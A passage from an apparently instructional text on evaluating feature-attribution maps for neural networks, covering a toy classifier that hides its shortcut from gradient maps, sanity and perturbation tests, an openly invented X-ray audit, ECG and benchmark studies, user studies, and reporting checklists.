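Someone who wants to hide a shortcut could use the same approach on purpose. Let x₁ measure the snow in a photograph and x₂ the muzzle, both from 0 to 1, and consider a network that answers "wolf" when this function is positive:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} 2 + x_2 & \text{if } x_1 > 0.5 \\ -2 + x_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The muzzle can change the output by at most 1, which is never enough to change its sign, so only the snow decides the label. But the gradient is (0, 1) everywhere except at the jump, so a gradient map gives all the importance to the muzzle. A real network would need a steep ramp instead of a jump, but this would make little difference. The map agrees perfectly with the human explanation and is very stable. This is a simple case of Black and colleagues' proof that a classifier can keep its labels while its gradients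 become almost anything.

Integrated Gradients would show that this network relies mostly on the snow. As the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises by 5, of which the method attributes 4 to the snow and 1 to the muzzle. But the calculation has to use steps small enough to detect the ramp, and the method could still be misleading for other networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that for a broad class of methods whose attributions add up to the change in output, infinitely many pairs of models share the same attribution for an input but respond in arbitrarily different ways when the input changes.

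Methods that hide parts of the image can also mislead. A network could learn to recognise the grey patches they leave behind, and use the muzzle when a patch is present and the snow otherwise.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe work by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models to imitate another model's predictions while producing different explanations. This shows that a model's predictions don't determine its explanation. But the imitators may also have computed their answers differently, in which case the different explanations could be correct. To show that an explanation is deceptive, researchers must also check that the model still depends on the evidence the explanation leaves out.

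That check doesn't require a map. Dembinsky and colleagues' shortcut-only images, for instance, contain the coloured square but no clothing. The equivalent for the function above is a photograph of bare snow, where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. The output is 2, so the network classifies the photograph as "wolf" even though there is no muzzle in it.

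## Running and reporting a full evaluation

Someone choosing an attribution method for one network can combine the tests described so far. The order of the tests matters because failing some of them makes every later score meaningless.

1. State what the maps are for. An auditor looking for shortcuts needs a method that finds small, unexpected cues, while a lender explaining a rejection needs to know which changes would alter the decision. The purpose determines which cue to plant in step 3 and which perturbation tests to use in step 4.
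2. Run a randomisation test. It needs no retraining, so it is the cheapest way to eliminate a method. Treat the result as a pass or a fail instead of a ranking, since noisy maps change the most.
3. Run a planted-feature test on a copy of the network with the same architecture and training recipe. This takes more work, but the correct answer is known. Train a second copy on images where the cue is present but doesn't predict the label. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps can flag a cue that the network ignores, and the second copy reveals such false alarms.
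4. Run two unlike perturbation tests on the original network, since the copy may behave differently. One can test whether the marked pixels were necessary and the other whether they were enough. They should also replace pixels in different ways, because two tests with the same replacement value may agree only for that reason.
5. Compare the stability of the methods that are left. If a map is accurate, its stability helps to show how far a finding extends to similar inputs. If the map is wrong, its stability is worthless.
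6. Read human agreement last. Once a method has passed the other tests, a low score is more likely to come from the network than from the method.

### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and an auditor suspects that it relies on a marker that one hospital prints in the corner. The auditor can test this by covering the marker, without using a map. The maps are for finding other printed cues that nobody has thought of.

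We'll call the three candidate methods OutlineMap, PatchMap and GridMap. PatchMap hides random combinations of small patches and records the output, while GridMap uses a coarse grid from a late layer. The methods and all the numbers are invented:

| Test | OutlineMap | PatchMap | GridMap | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the randomised network's map | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.07 | None |
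| Highest point on the planted marker | 3% | 93% | 6% | 2% (random map) |
| The same, for a copy that ignores the marker | 3% | 4% | 5% | 2% (random map) |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.58 (random ranking) |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.36 (random ranking) |
| Correlation after faint noise | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 (fixed map) |
| Highest point in the radiologists' regions | 74% | 35% | 66% | 40% (random map) |

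Someone who ran only the last two tests would choose OutlineMap and reject PatchMap. But OutlineMap's maps hardly change when random weights replace the trained ones, so they can't show what the network learned. They are stable and human-like because they trace the ribs and lungs in every X-ray. The auditor would normally stop testing OutlineMap after the random-weights test. Its deletion and insertion scores confirm that this would be right, since they are almost the same as a random ranking's.

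GridMap passes the randomisation test but misses the planted marker. The auditor counted a hit whenever the map's highest point was within one grid cell of the marker, so GridMap didn't lose points just for being coarse. Its perturbation scores are better than random, so it may still be useful for showing which lung influenced a diagnosis, but it isn't suitable for finding small printed cues.

The auditor keeps PatchMap because it highlights the marker when the copy uses it and doesn't when the copy ignores it. PatchMap's stability is only 0.70, but running it twice on the same X-ray gives a correlation of just 0.72, so nearly all the variation comes from its random patches. Using four times as many patches raises that correlation to 0.91.

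The auditor can now use the low human agreement to learn about the network. Of the 200 test X-rays, 130 have the hospital's marker. PatchMap's highest point is in the radiologists' regions in 54 of the 70 X-rays without a marker, but in only 16 of the 130 with one. The auditor then covers the marker in those 130 X-rays, and the diagnosis changes in 58 of them. Covering a patch of the same size in another corner changes the diagnosis in only 3. The network therefore relies on the marker, and this last check doesn't depend on trusting any of the three methods.

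PatchMap has passed only for small, visible cues. It might miss a slight blur if the auditor planted one, as real methods did in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. The network could therefore have other shortcuts even if the auditor found no other printed cues.

### Twelve methods on heart recordings

In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) ran several of these tests on a real medical task. They used 873,710 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), each reduced to one representative heartbeat. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights. They then made more than 1.5 million maps with 12 attribution methods.

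SmoothGrad had the most consistent maps across the ten networks, with an average correlation of 0.82. Guided Grad-CAM had the least consistent, at 0.29, and most methods were between 0.41 and 0.65.

Arends and colleagues ran a version of the ROAD perturbation test, replacing the top-ranked 30% of each recording in steps of 1%. They measured the network's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The AUROC started above 0.95 and fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad, about 0.65 for the plain gradient, gradient times input and DeepLiftSHAP, and 0.75 for most other methods. For Grad-CAM it fell only to 0.92. The paper reports no results for a random ranking, so we can't tell whether Grad-CAM did better than chance.

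SmoothGrad did best on both tests but had trouble with randomisation. Its maps still correlated somewhat with the originals after Arends and colleagues had randomised the whole network, as did those of the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation.

This evidence probably doesn't justify rejecting SmoothGrad. Its maps did change a great deal, unlike OutlineMap's. Some similarity may come from the data, because every recording has the same layout, with one heartbeat in the same position. If SmoothGrad records only the size of each gradient and not its sign, even a random network may give larger values to some parts of the beat than to others. The test also used only one network, for atrial fibrillation.

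The same effect could inflate the 0.82. The correlation between the maps of a trained network and a random one would be a useful reference. If that were 0.30, for example, some of the 0.82 would not come from what the networks had learned.

SmoothGrad's lead in the perturbation test is also open to question. Gradients measure sensitivity to small changes, and the test adds noise to the points that the map marks. A gradient-based method could therefore score well by finding points where noise easily changes the network's output. A second test that kept only the marked points would help show whether those points hold real evidence for the prediction.

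Arends and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are unsuitable for critical uses such as healthcare. They argue partly from an axiom that functionally equivalent networks, meaning those that give the same output for every input, should get the same attributions. Two networks with similar accuracy may not be equivalent in this sense. They themselves suggest that different starting weights can lead to different but equally valid internal representations. Low consistency between networks is a good reason not to treat one network's attribution map as a medical discovery, but it doesn't show that the map is wrong about that network.

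A planted-feature test would have helped settle which methods were faithful. In *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, Storås, Mæland and colleagues came closer to such a test by training a network to predict the lengths and heights of parts of the heartbeat. For these tasks, we know in advance where much of the relevant evidence should be.

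Grad-CAM's results differed sharply between tests. It did worst in Arends and colleagues' perturbation test, but it was the best of eleven methods in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022), which used two scores based on location and one based on removing parts of the signal. Grad-CAM's map may have been too coarse for a single heartbeat in Arends and colleagues' test, because their network repeatedly halves the length of its signal. Neither result reliably predicts how Grad-CAM will perform on a different ECG network, so it is sensible to run sanity checks before choosing a method, as *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2023) does.

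### Rankings that change with the metric

The largest comparison of this kind is LATEC, a benchmark that Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, built from 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics. It covers images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe a shape). These are the ranks of four methods on images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst:

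| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Region perturbation | IROF | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| LRP Attention | 4 | 6 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 12 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 16 | 12 | 10 |

Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and LRP Attention combines attention weights with importance passed back through a transformer. All five tests remove or restore parts of the image and are meant to measure faithfulness, but LRP Attention ranks first on two of them and second to last on another.

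Some of the differences make sense. Occlusion covers whole patches of an image, and it does much better on region perturbation and IROF, which remove whole regions. It may mark the right region without ranking the pixels inside it well. Someone who wants to know which region mattered should give those two tests more weight.

Stability scores also disagree. On images, Integrated Gradients ranks first on the Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity, but 11th or 12th on the three relative scores (RIS, ROS and RRS). Differences in scale could explain this, because small values in a map improve the first two scores, which are absolute, but not the relative ones.

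Klein and colleagues also tested whether metrics for the same property agreed about a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. The metrics did so in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT. Random rankings would pass the test about 10% of the time, so the metrics show some agreement about these last four methods, but not much.

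Agreement between metrics doesn't show that they are right. The three complexity metrics, which measure how concise a map is, agreed almost perfectly. But Klein and colleagues distrust them because the metrics treat every pixel separately, so a few scattered pixels count as simpler than one compact blob, even though a person would surely find the blob simpler.

Other choices mattered less than the metric. Rankings were usually similar across datasets and networks of the same general kind, though they differed between images, scans and point clouds. Scores can still vary between datasets when the rankings are similar. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets and found that explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the dataset and wasn't always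 related to how well the model predicted. A method could therefore rank first of the three on every dataset but give good explanations on only some of them.

Klein and colleagues recommend ranking methods on many metrics, then reporting each method's average rank with its standard deviation. The standard deviation is essential because a method with an average rank of 9 could be mediocre on every test, or first on half of them and last on the rest. An average rank also gives every metric equal weight, including metrics that are nearly the same and metrics that suit a different purpose, and it can't show whether the top-ranked method is good enough to use. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that LATEC only compares methods with each other and includes no synthetic cases with known answers.

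Dembinsky and colleagues' review covers 41 groups of metrics for seven properties, including faithfulness, stability and human agreement. There are 10,660 ways to pick three of these groups, so a researcher who chooses after seeing the results can probably find three that favour a preferred method. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that even the well-known faithfulness tests ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion give different rankings. Naming the metrics before running them, with a reason for each, makes it much harder to choose them for their results.

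### Whether people can use the maps

A faithful attribution map can still be useless to the person reading it. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured usefulness by asking people to predict a network's answers. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some also saw attribution maps while they studied, but nobody saw maps during the test, because a map could give away the answer.

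The study had 1,150 participants and three tasks. In the first, a network used the background to tell wolves from huskies. People who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of its answers in the last session, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. SmoothGrad and occlusion also helped. In the second task, the network separated two families of leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart, and the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped. In the third, the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods helped.

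Colin and colleagues then compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score. The relation was weak and, if anything, negative. Some of the methods that scored best for faithfulness were among the least useful. The researchers suggest that maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the network uses but not which features of those parts it responds to. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know whether the network is responding to their size, shape or colour.

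This is good evidence that a better deletion score doesn't guarantee a more useful map, but weaker evidence that faithfulness itself doesn't matter, because there were only six methods for each task and deletion is one imperfect test of it. The maps also differed in appearance, and a coarse Grad-CAM blob may be easier to remember than thousands of scattered pixels.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by controlling how accurate the explanations were. They invented a classifier for artificial time series, so they knew which stretch of each series determined the classifier's answer. Four groups of about 50 people saw highlights that overlapped this stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without it.

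People predicted the classifier less accurately at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, but 55% was no worse than 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. More correct explanations can therefore help people, but small improvements may not. We can't convert these percentages into deletion scores, so we can't tell from this study how much the scores of two real methods must differ before users benefit.

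Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than chance. Some predicted the answers well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the highlights were fully correct, which is a serious problem for studies that rely on ratings. For example, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether maps gave enough information and made them trust the network. Their answers can show which maps people like, but not whether the maps help them understand the network.

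Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants because they are cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make correct predictions without using the explanation. A language model may predict that a film review is positive by reading the review itself, so its success doesn't show whether the map helped. Researchers should at least run the same language model without the explanation and report the difference. Even a large difference wouldn't show that a person would benefit from the map.

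### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for studies that use attribution maps, so that readers know the assumptions behind each map. The scores need the same treatment:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Distance | The similarity measure, whether it keeps signs, and any scaling or smoothing of the maps |
| Perturbation | The kind, size and number of changes, and what replaces any removed parts |
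| Filter | Which inputs the study left out, and how many remained |
| Threshold | The cutoff or number of top features, preferably with scores over a range |
| Controls | The scores of a random ranking, a fixed map and a randomised network |
| Retrained models | How many there were, and whether the data, the starting weights or both changed |
| Spread | How much the scores vary between inputs, between models and between metrics |

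Controls are often the easiest item to add. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports that removing the top 20% of features lowered a network's confidence by 42.6%, while removing a random choice of features lowered it by 12.4%. The first figure means little without the second, which shows that most of the drop depended on which features the maps marked.

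In the invented audit, a reader would need much more than PatchMap's stability score of 0.70. A usable report would say that the auditor made 20 copies of each of 200 X-rays, added faint noise to each copy with a standard deviation of 1% of the pixel range, and dropped the 3% of copies whose diagnosis changed. It would also give the average Spearman correlation between the original and new maps, with signs kept, as 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.11 between X-rays, and the average correlation between two runs on the same unaltered X-ray as 0.72.
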